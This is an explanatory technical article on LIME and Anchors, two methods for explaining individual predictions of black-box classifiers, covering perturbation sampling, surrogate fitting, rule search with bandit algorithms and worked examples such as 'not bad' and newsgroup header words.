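# LIME and Anchors: explaining the predictions of black-box classifiers with local weights, rules and submodular pick

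## What does it mean to explain one prediction of a black-box classifier?

LIME and Anchors are two methods for explaining individual predictions of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as emails, photographs or loan applications into classes. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME in 2016 and Anchors in 2018. Both methods feed the classifier altered copies of an input, record how its output changes without examining its internals, and summarize the results in a form short enough for a person to read. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) returns a few features of the input, each with a weight, while Anchors returns an if-then rule.

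*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, defines explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that help a person understand how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu from a patient's record. The explanation is a short list of symptoms, with sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can judge whether these are sensible grounds for the prediction without knowing anything about the model.

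An explanation of this kind describes the model, so a bad model can have a good explanation. It does not show what causes outcomes in the world. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that people in high-stakes fields often misread each feature's share as a causal effect.

### Why test accuracy is not enough

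Developers usually judge a classifier by its held-out accuracy. They train it on part of their labelled data and measure how often it classifies the rest correctly. But both parts come from the same collection. If an accident of data collection links a feature to the right answer, the link appears in both parts, and a model that relies on it scores well.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 newsgroups, a standard collection of online discussion posts. It reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belong to the atheism class.

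To test the classifier on data from another source, they gathered 819 web pages on each subject. It classified 57.3% of them correctly, compared with about 50% for random guessing. They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading features by hand. This version was less accurate on the held-out posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the version that did worse on the web pages.

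Looking through the raw data doesn't reliably reveal such problems. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same collection, by Groce and others, whose participants examined many of a classifier's mistakes without noticing the problem. They also cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the answer. That would be very hard to spot in a table of predictions but easy in an explanation that listed "patient ID" among the reasons.

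The problem is still common. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a widely used fake-news corpus of 21,417 genuine articles from one news agency and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Models trained on the corpus score around 0.99 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed fakes and false alarms. Verma then tested three of them on LIAR, an independently built set of short political claims. Given one true and one false claim, they ranked the pair correctly only 54 to 57% of the time.

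Verma's audit also suggests a limit on what short explanations can reveal. Removing the agency's name, the leaked metadata and the duplicate articles lowered F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, and deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words still left it at 0.926. The models were picking up a house style spread thinly across the whole vocabulary. A list of half a dozen words would probably reveal the agency's name but much less of the style.

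Two decisions depend on knowing what a model relies on. A doctor has to decide whether to act on a prediction about one patient, while a hospital installing the model has to decide whether it will behave reasonably on all future patients. Ribeiro and colleagues call these trusting a prediction and trusting a model. An explanation of a single prediction directly informs the doctor's decision. The hospital needs several explanations chosen to represent the model, and Ribeiro and colleagues devised a procedure called submodular pick to select them.

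People affected by a decision also want reasons, and in the European Union they have a legal claim to them. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, and that handing over the algorithm does not meet that standard. It added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The press release names no technique, but this suggestion resembles what LIME and Anchors do.

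### Working from outputs alone

One alternative to explaining a black box is to use only models that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree or a linear formula with a few terms. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue against requiring this in general. They think a model can't be both accurate and readable for a task like judging the sentiment of a sentence, because the vocabulary is too large for a short set of rules and words change one another's meaning, as in negation. A team that replaces one readable model with another may also have to retrain its users, and it will struggle to compare a rule-based candidate with a tree-based one.

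They concede that a black box may be unacceptable when law or ethics demands an exact explanation, and that a readable model with a few well-chosen features may be the better choice when it is just as accurate.

In this literature, a *black box* is a model that can be queried for outputs but whose inner workings the explanation does not use. An example is a credit-scoring service that takes in an application and returns a score. Even a simple formula with every coefficient published counts as a black box if the explainer ignores the coefficients. A method is *model-agnostic* if it needs only the model's outputs, so the same program can explain a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) or a neural network.

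Researchers had explained models from their outputs before LIME. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik trained a decision tree to imitate an entire neural network. In 2010, Strumbelj and Kononenko altered inputs and observed how the model's output changed. LIME combines these two ideas and applies them around one input at a time. This restriction matters because an imitation of the whole model that is simple enough to read leaves out much of what the model does, while an accurate one is too complex to read.

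A *local explanation* avoids the dilemma by describing only how the model behaves near one input. For instance, it is easy to explain why a sentiment model rates "This is not bad." as positive, even when nobody can explain the whole model.

### One sentence, four outputs

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a sentiment model takes the review "This movie is not bad", an example from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), and returns the probability that the review is positive. Suppose also that only "not" and "bad" affect this probability, and that the model predicts "positive" whenever the probability exceeds 0.5. The probabilities in the table are invented.

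| Words kept | Altered copy | Probability of "positive" | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | This movie is not bad | 0.9 | positive |
| only "bad" | This movie is bad | 0.1 | negative |
| only "not" | This movie is not | 0.3 | negative |
| neither | This movie is | 0.6 | positive |

Compared with the bottom row, adding either "not" or "bad" alone lowers the probability, but adding both raises it. The effect of each word depends on whether the other is there, and any explanation of this prediction has to deal with that somehow.

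The *interpretable representation* is the set of human-readable parts that an explanation refers to. Here it is the presence or absence of each of the five words, even if the model computes with word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words. For a photograph, the parts are patches of similar pixels; for a row in a table, they are value ranges, such as an age between 28 and 37. The five words give 32 combinations of presence and absence, so each row above covers eight altered copies with the same output.

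The *perturbation distribution* is the rule by which a method generates altered copies of the input. *LIME*, Ribeiro's introductory blog post of April 2016, gives the example of randomly removing words from "I hate this movie" to produce "I hate movie", "I movie" and so on. For text, Anchors instead replaces words with randomly chosen ones of the same part of speech, favouring those similar in meaning. In the table, a deleted word and a replaced one count as the same, but with a real model the choice can change the answer. Sarpong and Commey list the perturbation distribution among the assumptions that define a method, because it determines which neighbourhood counts as local.

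A *model call* is one query of the black box on one altered input. Filling in the table takes four calls. The number of calls is the natural measure of how much work a method does, because calls are the only source of information about the model when just its outputs are available.

Two more terms apply to rules. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the original input, $z$ for an altered copy and $D$ for the perturbation distribution. Let $A$ be a rule, meaning a set of conditions on the interpretable representation, with $A(z)=1$ when $z$ satisfies all of them and 0 otherwise. The *precision* of the rule is the share of altered copies satisfying it that receive the original prediction:

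$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z\mid A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\right]$$

Here $D(z\mid A)$ restricts the altered copies to those that satisfy $A$, and the bracket is 1 when the predicted class stays the same and 0 when it changes. If 96 of 100 such copies keep the original class, the estimated precision is 0.96. The *rule coverage* is the share of inputs to which the rule applies:

$$\mathrm{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\left[A(z)\right]$$

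If 20 of 100 altered copies contain both "not" and "bad", a rule requiring those two words has an estimated coverage of 0.2. The formula counts altered copies, but in their experiments Ribeiro and colleagues measure coverage on real test data, as the share of unseen cases that a user can predict from an explanation. Neither coverage nor precision measures whether the model is right, so a rule can have a precision of 1 even if the model is wrong every time the rule applies.

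### A weight for each word, or a rule

LIME explains a positive prediction by giving each important word a weight, which it obtains by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on the altered copies. The sign of the weight shows which way the word pushes the prediction, and the size shows how strongly. Readers can subtract weights to estimate the classifier's output without those words. In the blog post, a newsgroups classifier gives one message a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism, and the explanation assigns 0.14 to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP". Subtracting both weights leaves 0.31, which is close to the classifier's probability when the two words are removed.

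"Not bad" is harder to explain, because separate weights for each word can't show that the two work together. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a neural network that rated "This is not bad." as positive. Both "not" and "bad" received positive weights, although only the combination was responsible for the prediction. The weights are reasonable for that sentence, since both words belong to the phrase that makes it positive. But someone who concluded from them that the network generally treats "bad" as positive would be seriously misled.

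Anchors explains a prediction with a rule, such as "if 'not' and 'bad' are present, predict positive". The rule is an *anchor* if its conditions are true of the original input and its precision reaches a chosen threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. An anchor does not rank the two words or show whether either one pushes the prediction towards positive or negative. It also does not apply when one of the words is missing, so a careful reader asked what the classifier would predict for "This movie is bad" should answer "I don't know".

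Ribeiro and colleagues moved from weights to rules because people use an explanation to predict what the model will do on other inputs. In their view, a person understands a model only if their confident predictions of its behaviour on unseen inputs are usually correct. A linear explanation holds near one input but doesn't show how far from that input it still applies. In their example, one sentence contains "not bad" and another contains "not good". Readers who see a positive weight on "not" in the explanation of the first sentence may expect the word to have a positive influence in the second too, but it doesn't. Ribeiro and colleagues call this problem unclear coverage.

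They add that the problem persists even where the model is close to linear around the input. A reader can easily check whether a sentence contains "not" and "bad", but to know whether the weights apply to another sentence, they would have to judge the distance between the two sentences much as the method does, which people may not be able to do.

This argument seems right about where an explanation applies, because the "not bad" table shows that the same word can push the prediction in opposite directions in sentences only a few edits apart. It does not show that rules are more informative than weights. A rule gets its clear boundary by leaving out information that weights convey. Ribeiro and colleagues say that weights may be the better choice for a prediction close to the line between two classes, where a rule needs many conditions and applies to very few inputs.

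Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented LIME at the data-mining conference KDD in 2016. By November, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NIPS, had proposed anchor-LIME, a version that produces high-precision rules with clear boundaries. The full method appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018 under the name Anchors.

LIME remained popular after its inventors had an alternative. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), a paper on displaying explanations in right-to-left languages, says this is because LIME works with any model and is faster than an exact computation of SHAP, a rival method that uses game theory to divide credit among features. The paper adds that LIME remains popular even though repeated runs on the same input can give different explanations.

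## How does LIME turn a prediction into a short list of weights?

LIME obtains its weights by fitting a *surrogate*, a simple model that approximates the black box near one input. The surrogate is usually a linear formula with a few terms. LIME fits it using altered copies of the input, giving more influence to copies closer to the original.

Each step can be done in more than one way. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) sort later variants of LIME by the step they change: choosing the parts of the input, generating the copies, fitting the surrogate or displaying the result. Even the lime package, the open-source software from LIME's inventors, differs from the published algorithm in several places.

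### From a sentence to a set of samples

LIME first describes the input as a row of ones and zeros, with one entry for each part of the interpretable representation. A 1 means the part is present, so the original input, written $x'$, is all ones. For "This movie is not bad", $x'=(1,1,1,1,1)$. An altered copy $z'$ has zeros where parts are missing, so "This movie is bad" becomes $(1,1,1,0,1)$.

The black box can't take such a row as input, so LIME converts the row back into an ordinary sentence $z$ and runs the model once on $z$ to get $f(z)$, the probability of the class it is explaining. If there are more than two classes, LIME explains each one separately.

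LIME makes each copy by randomly choosing how many parts to change, and then which ones. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the package does this for text. The package picks a number between one and the number of distinct words, all equally likely, then randomly chooses that many distinct words and deletes every occurrence of them. Under this rule, 20% of the copies of "This movie is not bad" contain both "not" and "bad", and 40% contain neither.

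Many of the copies are broken English, such as "movie not". *LIME-LLM* (2026), a variant of LIME, uses fluent rewrites of the sentence instead. A more modest option for classifiers that use word order is available in the package itself. According to its documentation, *lime package*, it can treat each position in the text as a separate part and replace each removed word with a placeholder.

### Closer copies count for more

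Because the surrogate has to be accurate only near the input, LIME gives each copy a proximity, which falls as the copy gets further from the original:

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how quickly the proximity falls as $D$ grows. An exact copy has a proximity of 1, and a copy at distance $\sigma$ has a proximity of about 0.37. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest straight-line distance for images and, for text, cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two rows of numbers. The package uses cosine distance for both.

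For text, a copy that lacks $s$ of the $d$ distinct words is at a distance of $1-\sqrt{1-s/d}$ from the original. The package divides the squared distance by $2\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$ and sets the width $\sigma$ to 0.25. For a sentence of five distinct words, a copy then has a proximity of 0.91 with one word missing, 0.67 with two, 0.34 with three and 0.09 with four.

Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the proximity depends only on how many words are missing. If the original text is "This movie is not bad", then "This movie is bad" and "This is not bad" get the same weight, although only the first reverses the meaning. *LIME-LLM* addresses this by averaging two similarities, one based on shared words and one based on meaning, as measured by sentence embeddings. Mardaoui and Garreau also know of no principled way to choose the kernel width.

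Changing the proximities can bring LIME close to Kernel SHAP, a way of approximating SHAP's division of credit. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) note in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that Kernel SHAP solves a very similar fitting problem with different proximities.

### Choosing a few features and fitting their weights

Ribeiro and colleagues state the aim of the whole procedure in one formula:

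$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

$G$ is the family of surrogates LIME can choose from, such as linear formulas or decision trees. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how unfaithful a surrogate $g$ is to the black box $f$ near the input $x$. $\Omega$ measures how complex the surrogate is, for example by the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a formula. The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the surrogate with the lowest sum of $\mathcal{L}$ and $\Omega$. Without $\Omega$, the best linear surrogate would generally give some weight to every word in the text, which would make the explanation too long to read.

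For a linear surrogate, $g(z')=w_g\cdot z'$, the measure of unfaithfulness is a weighted squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z'_i)\bigr)^2\,\pi_x(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the $i$th of the $N$ copies and $z'_i$ is its row of ones and zeros. For each copy, LIME squares the difference between the black box's output and the surrogate's, then multiplies the result by the copy's proximity. A large error on a distant copy may therefore add less to the total loss than a small error on a close one.

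The paper's experiments limit each formula to at most $K$ non-zero weights. The complexity term $\Omega$ is zero for a formula within that limit and infinite for a longer one. Finding the best $K$ features exactly would mean comparing every possible set of them, and there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six words out of 100.

Ribeiro and colleagues use a shortcut that they call K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of linear regression that penalizes the total size of the weights. When the penalty is strong enough, all the weights are zero. As it weakens, features get nonzero weights a few at a time, starting with those that best predict the output, and LIME stops when it has $K$ of them. The penalty also makes the weights too small, so LIME refits the $K$ chosen features by least squares, which finds the weights with the lowest loss.

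The package uses Lasso only if the user asks for it. By default, it builds explanations of up to six features by adding one feature at a time. For longer ones, it fits a formula with all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. It then fits the final weights by ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the weights. Garreau and von Luxburg found that this penalty makes practically no difference with the package's usual 5,000 copies. The selection rule could matter more, because it determines which features the reader sees.

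### Fitting "not bad"

The four invented outputs for "This movie is not bad" show how the fit handles two words when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose LIME samples each combination of "not" and "bad" once and gives all four the same proximity. The surrogate has a starting value and one weight for each word. The least-squares weight of a word is then the average output with the word minus the average output without it.

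When "not" is present, the outputs are 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.60. When it is absent, they are 0.1 and 0.6, which average 0.35. The weight of "not" is the difference between these averages, 0.25. The same calculation for "bad" gives a weight of 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05. The starting value is 0.325.

| Words kept | Black box | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.9 | 0.325 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.625 | 0.275 too low |
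| only "bad" | 0.1 | 0.325 + 0.05 = 0.375 | 0.275 too high |
| only "not" | 0.3 | 0.325 + 0.25 = 0.575 | 0.275 too high |
| neither | 0.6 | 0.325 | 0.275 too low |

Every fitted value is off by 0.275, and two of the four fall on the wrong side of 0.5. More samples would not help, because these four rows already fully describe the model near this sentence. The errors arise because a sum of weights must add the same amount for "not" whether or not "bad" is present. In the black box, "not" raises the probability by 0.8 when "bad" is present and lowers it by 0.3 when it isn't. The weight of 0.25 is the average of these two effects.

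In practice, LIME gives more weight to samples closer to the original sentence. With the package's sampling rule and proximities, and with only "not" and "bad" in the formula, the weights settle at about 0.43 for "not" and 0.23 for "bad" as the number of copies grows. Both are clearly positive, as they were for the neural network in the Anchors paper. Weighting by proximity makes the surrogate more accurate for the original sentence, where its error is now only 0.14, but less accurate for sentences further away, such as the copies with neither word, where its error is 0.51.

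### Patches of an image

*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* (2016), an introductory article by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, uses a photograph of a tree frog as its example. LIME divides the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It makes copies with some of the patches greyed out and uses the classifier to estimate how likely each copy is to contain a tree frog. It then fits a linear formula with one weight per patch and shows the patches with the highest positive weights, leaving the rest grey.

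*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes how the LIME package makes altered copies of an image. In each copy, the package hides each patch with a probability of one half and fills hidden patches with their own average colour. With the paper's example of an image split into 72 patches, nearly every copy has about half of them hidden, so LIME rarely tests the image with only one or two patches missing. For text, by contrast, LIME is as likely to remove one word as any other number of words.

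How LIME fills a hidden patch also affects the patch's weight. A patch that is almost all one colour looks much the same after LIME "hides" it, and Garreau and Mardaoui's formula suggests that its weight could be near zero even if the classifier relies on it.

They also worked out the weights LIME gives for a very simple model, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape falls within a single patch, that patch gets a weight of about 1. If it is split across $p$ patches, each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$, which is 0.5 for two patches and about 0.06 for five. The weights shrink for the same reason as in the "not bad" problem. With five patches, hiding any one changes the output from 1 to 0 if the other four are visible, but most of LIME's copies already have at least one of those four hidden, so hiding the fifth rarely makes a difference.

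In this case, LIME finds the right patches and correctly gives them equal weights. But the size of a weight doesn't measure the effect of removing that patch alone.

### Ranges in a table

A number in a table can't simply be absent, so the package has to define absence another way. Garreau and von Luxburg set out its default procedure for numerical columns:

1. It divides each column into four ranges, each containing a quarter of the training data.
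2. For each copy, it picks one of the four ranges at random in every column, and then draws a value within that range from a bell curve cut off at the range's ends.
3. It records a 1 if the copy's value falls in the same range as the original value and a 0 if it doesn't.

For numeric columns, each weight applies to a range of values. An explanation might show that a value between 1.5 and 7.8 in the third column raises the prediction. For categorical columns, such as marital status, the LIME package draws values according to how often they occur in the training data and records a 1 when the category matches that of the example being explained.

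On average, a copy matches the original in only a quarter of the numerical columns. The package also draws each column separately, ignoring correlations between them, so a copy may combine an age of 20 with 30 years of work experience. The procedure uses only the ranges, so two people whose values fall in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the model gives them different predictions.

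The table version is only loosely local. *lime package* gives the default kernel width as $0.75\sqrt{d}$ for a table with $d$ columns. At that width, a copy that falls in a different range in every column has a proximity of 0.41, compared with 1 for a copy that matches in all of them. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, which would raise the 0.41 to 0.51. Users can choose a narrower width. They can also turn off the division into ranges, but the package then centres its random values on the average of the training data unless the user sets it to centre them on the row being explained.

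### Header words and a fretboard

The newsgroups classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host" was a support vector machine, which separated the classes with a curved boundary. LIME's list showed only that these header words mattered for one message. To find out why, Ribeiro and colleagues had to count how often "Posting" occurs in each class of the training data. Deleting the headers would not have been enough to fix the classifier, because it would then have relied on the names of people who posted often.

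In their introductory article, Ribeiro and colleagues found the same shortcut in a random forest of 500 trees, which they trained on the same two classes and which reached 92.4% accuracy. LIME's six-word explanation of a correct prediction again led them to "Posting", which appeared in only two training messages about Christianity. Since two very different kinds of model relied on the header, the fault seems to lie in the data.

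In the paper's image example, Google's Inception neural network classified a photograph that included an acoustic guitar. It gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME separately for each of these classes with $K=10$ and displayed the patches with positive weights. For "electric guitar", the patches covered the fretboard, which looks much the same on both kinds of guitar. The researchers argue that this should increase trust in the network even though its top answer was wrong, because the mistake is reasonable.

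LIME outputs only the patches. People looking at the picture supply the explanation that the network confused the guitars because their fretboards look alike. That explanation is plausible, but more elaborate ones are harder to check. For the tree frog photograph, the network's second and third guesses were "pool table" and "balloon". Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the frog's eyes and hands resemble billiard balls on a green background, and that a heart in the picture resembles a red balloon. LIME's weights fit this reading, but they would fit equally well if the network were responding to some other property of the same patches, such as their texture.

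### Two limits that LIME's inventors concede

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen parts can't explain some behaviour, such as a model labelling sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone belongs to the whole image, so no list of present and absent patches can show that the label depends on it. LIME would still return a list, since the fitting procedure always produces weights.

"Why Should I Trust You?" also acknowledges that a model may be so non-linear, even close to the input, that no linear surrogate is faithful to it. The phrase "not bad" is a small example of this. The paper proposes measuring how well the surrogate matches the black box on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. The LIME package reports this as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For the four equally weighted samples it is only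 0.18, which is a reason not to make much of the weights 0.25 and 0.05. A high score is less informative than a low one because it covers only the kinds of copies that LIME happened to generate.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the same score could help choose between several families of surrogates, but they left this for future work. A decision tree that checks first for "not" and then for "bad" would reproduce all four outputs exactly. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear formula with neural networks structured as decision trees. With a tree, the reader loses the single weight per word that makes LIME's output so quick to read. A more flexible surrogate also doesn't help explain the "retro" classifier, because a tree that checks which patches are present can't represent sepia either.

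## How does Anchors find a rule that is enough for a prediction?

Anchors looks for a small set of conditions, all true of the input, that is enough to keep the prediction the same whatever happens to the rest of the input. It does this without fitting a surrogate. For "This movie is not bad", there are five conditions to choose from, one for the presence of each word.

### What counts as an anchor

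A rule $A$ is an anchor for an input $x$ if it is true of $x$ and its precision is at least a chosen threshold $\tau$. With a black box, nobody can compute the precision exactly, because it is an average over every altered copy that satisfies the rule. Anchors can only estimate it from a sample, so Ribeiro and colleagues add a level of confidence to the definition:

$$P\bigl(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau\bigr)\ge 1-\delta,\qquad A(x)=1$$

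The parameters $\tau$ and $\delta$ allow for different kinds of failure. With $\tau=0.95$, the model may give another class to up to 5% of the copies that satisfy the rule. With $\delta=0.05$, there is up to a 5% chance that an unlucky sample leads Anchors to accept a rule whose true precision is below 0.95. Sarpong and Commey instead state the definition with a single probability and use $\delta$ for the share of copies whose class may change, which is $1-\tau$ in the notation used here.

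Several rules usually qualify. A rule that matches the input exactly always does, because only the input itself satisfies it, but it tells the reader nothing about any other input. Anchors therefore looks for the qualifying rule with the largest rule coverage:

$$\max_{A\ \text{s.t.}\ P(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau)\ge 1-\delta}\ \mathrm{cov}(A)$$

An anchor is a sufficient condition for the prediction, but the prediction may stay the same without it. In the invented outputs for "This movie is not bad", the model also rates "This movie is" as positive, which contains neither "not" nor "bad".

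### Building a rule one condition at a time

There are too many possible rules to check every one. Five words allow 32 combinations of conditions, 20 words allow about a million, and 50 words allow about $10^{15}$. Each combination would need its own sample of model calls.

Ribeiro and colleagues also considered generating one very large set of altered copies and running an existing rule-learning method on it. They rejected this because it would need too many copies, especially for text. If each word has an even chance of staying in a copy, only one copy in 1,024 contains any particular ten words, so a general collection would include very few copies that could test a long rule. Anchors instead generates copies for each rule it tests, keeping the rule's conditions fixed and varying only the rest of the input.

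The simplest version of the search is greedy, meaning that it makes the best available choice at each step and never goes back:

1. Start with the empty rule, which has no conditions and applies to every input.
2. Form a set of candidates, each of which adds one unused condition to the current rule.
3. Estimate the precision of each candidate and keep the best one.
4. Stop if the rule qualifies as an anchor. Otherwise, return to step 2.

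Adding a condition can never increase a rule's coverage. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025), which presents a faster version of the method, describes a search in which precision gradually increases as coverage falls. That is the usual pattern, but a new condition can also leave precision unchanged or lower it.

Greedy search does not use coverage. It looks for a short rule, because short rules tend to apply more widely and are easier to read. *Nothing Else Matters*, the workshop paper that preceded Anchors, explicitly set the goal of finding the rule with the fewest conditions among those that are precise enough. However, a shorter rule can have lower coverage. In a table of people, one rare condition, such as a very large capital gain, may apply to fewer rows than two common conditions together.

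### Spending model calls where the doubt is

The greedy search makes its model calls in step 3. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice between candidates as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, because giving every candidate the same number of samples would waste calls on hopeless candidates and might still not separate the closest ones.

The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player faces several machines with unknown payout rates and wants to identify the best one in as few pulls as possible. In Anchors, each candidate rule is an arm. To pull an arm, Anchors generates one altered copy that satisfies the rule and calls the model on it once. The reward is 1 if the copy keeps the original class and 0 if it doesn't, so an arm's average reward over many pulls approaches the rule's precision. Only the final choice of arm matters in Anchors, whereas a gambler would also care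 about the rewards collected along the way.

Anchors makes this choice with KL-LUCB, a procedure from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. The letters LUCB refer to lower and upper confidence bounds, the ends of a range that very probably contains the true precision. The range is wide when a candidate has few samples and narrows as more come in. After an initial sample of each candidate, the procedure repeats the following steps:

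1. Find the leader, which is the candidate with the highest estimated precision.
2. Find its strongest rival, which is the other candidate with the highest upper bound.
3. If the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, stop and return the leader.
4. Otherwise, draw one more sample for each of these two and update their bounds.

The strongest rival may have a lower estimate than the second-best candidate if it has so few samples that its precision could still turn out to be very high. *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits* (Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues, 2012), which introduced the LUCB procedure, justifies sampling these two arms because they are the most likely to cause a mistake. The number of samples therefore depends on how hard the choice is, whereas an earlier procedure by two of the same researchers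 needed as many samples for an easy choice as for a hard one.

If $A$ is the candidate that KL-LUCB returns and $A^*$ is the candidate with the highest true precision, the guarantee is:

$$P\bigl(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\mathrm{prec}(A^*)-\varepsilon\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

With the paper's settings of $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that the chosen candidate's precision is within 0.1 of the best candidate's. The guarantee applies to a single step, in which every candidate extends a rule the search has already chosen, so it doesn't show that those earlier choices were good.

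The letters KL stand for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For two coins that land heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$, it is:

$$d(p,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ samples kept the original class, the confidence range contains every $q$ for which $n\,d(\hat p,q)\le\beta$. A larger $\beta$ makes the range wider. KL-LUCB increases $\beta$ as the number of candidates and rounds grows, so that all the bounds are likely to hold at once.

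When precision is close to 0 or 1, these KL ranges are narrower than those from the Hoeffding bound, a standard formula that the workshop version of Anchors used. Suppose 95 of 100 samples keep their class and $\beta=3$, which gives about 95% confidence in each bound for a single check. The KL range is then 0.88 to 0.99, and the Hoeffding range is 0.83 to 1. If 50 of the 100 samples keep their class, both methods give 0.38 to 0.62.

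Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos (2017), in *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing*, found the same advantage in the *New Yorker*'s weekly cartoon caption contest, where readers rate about 5,000 captions and many get average scores close to zero. They also showed that when the best arm has a mean of 1, the number of samples needed to rule out an arm that is worse by $\Delta$ grows roughly with $1/\Delta$, compared with $1/\Delta^2$ for the standard bounds. Anchors should benefit most in its last steps, when some candidates have a precision close to 1. In the early steps, precision may still be close to one half, where the two kinds of bound hardly differ.

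The best candidate may not be an anchor. If the confidence range for its precision still includes $\tau$, Anchors keeps sampling until the whole range is above or below $\tau$. If every sample keeps its class, 59 samples are enough for a single check at $\tau=0.95$ with $\delta=0.05$, because a rule with a precision of only 0.95 would keep the class in all 59 less than 5% of the time.

### A five-way tie

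The "not bad" example is difficult for a greedy search. If each word outside the rule stays in a copy with probability one half, the four combinations of keeping or dropping "not" and "bad" are equally likely under the empty rule, and the model predicts "positive" for two of them.

| Rule | Combinations of "not" and "bad" it allows | Classes | Precision | Rule coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | all four | two positive, two negative | 0.5 | 1 |
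| "not" | both words, only "not" | one positive, one negative | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| "bad" | both words, only "bad" | one positive, one negative | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| "not" and "bad" | both words | positive | 1 | 1/4 |

Neither "not" nor "bad" raises the precision above 0.5 by itself. The other three words, "This", "movie" and "is", have no effect on the model, so all five candidate rules are tied at a precision of 0.5 at the first step.

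KL-LUCB needs the tolerance $\varepsilon$ because some candidates may be equally good. If $\varepsilon$ were zero, it would keep sampling until one candidate's range lay entirely above the others, which can't happen with equal candidates unless one of the bounds is wrong. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it stops once the ranges are narrow enough to show that no other candidate can be much better than the current best. Near-ties can still require very many samples. In that case, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest raising $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$, or setting a maximum number of samples.

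The tolerance lets the search continue, but chance decides which of the five words enters the rule. If the word is "not" or "bad", adding the other one at the second step raises the precision to 1, and the search finds the right rule. If the word is "movie", the four candidates at the next step are also tied at 0.5. Greedy search can't remove "movie" later, so the final rule contains an unnecessary condition.

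If greedy search is equally likely to pick each tied word, it returns the two-word rule only 40% of the time, a three-word rule 30%, a four-word rule 20% and the whole sentence 10%. All these rules have a precision of 1, but the whole sentence has a coverage of only 1/32.

### Keeping ten rules instead of one

Ribeiro and colleagues reduce this problem with *beam search*, which keeps the $B$ best rules at each step instead of one. They set $B=10$ and used beam search for all their examples and experiments. The search works as follows:

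1. Extend every rule in the current set by one condition.
2. Discard any new rule whose coverage is no larger than that of the best anchor found so far.
3. Use KL-LUCB to choose the $B$ most precise of the remaining rules.
4. Check which of these qualify as anchors, and record the one with the largest coverage if it beats the previous best.
5. Repeat until no candidates remain, then return the recorded anchor.

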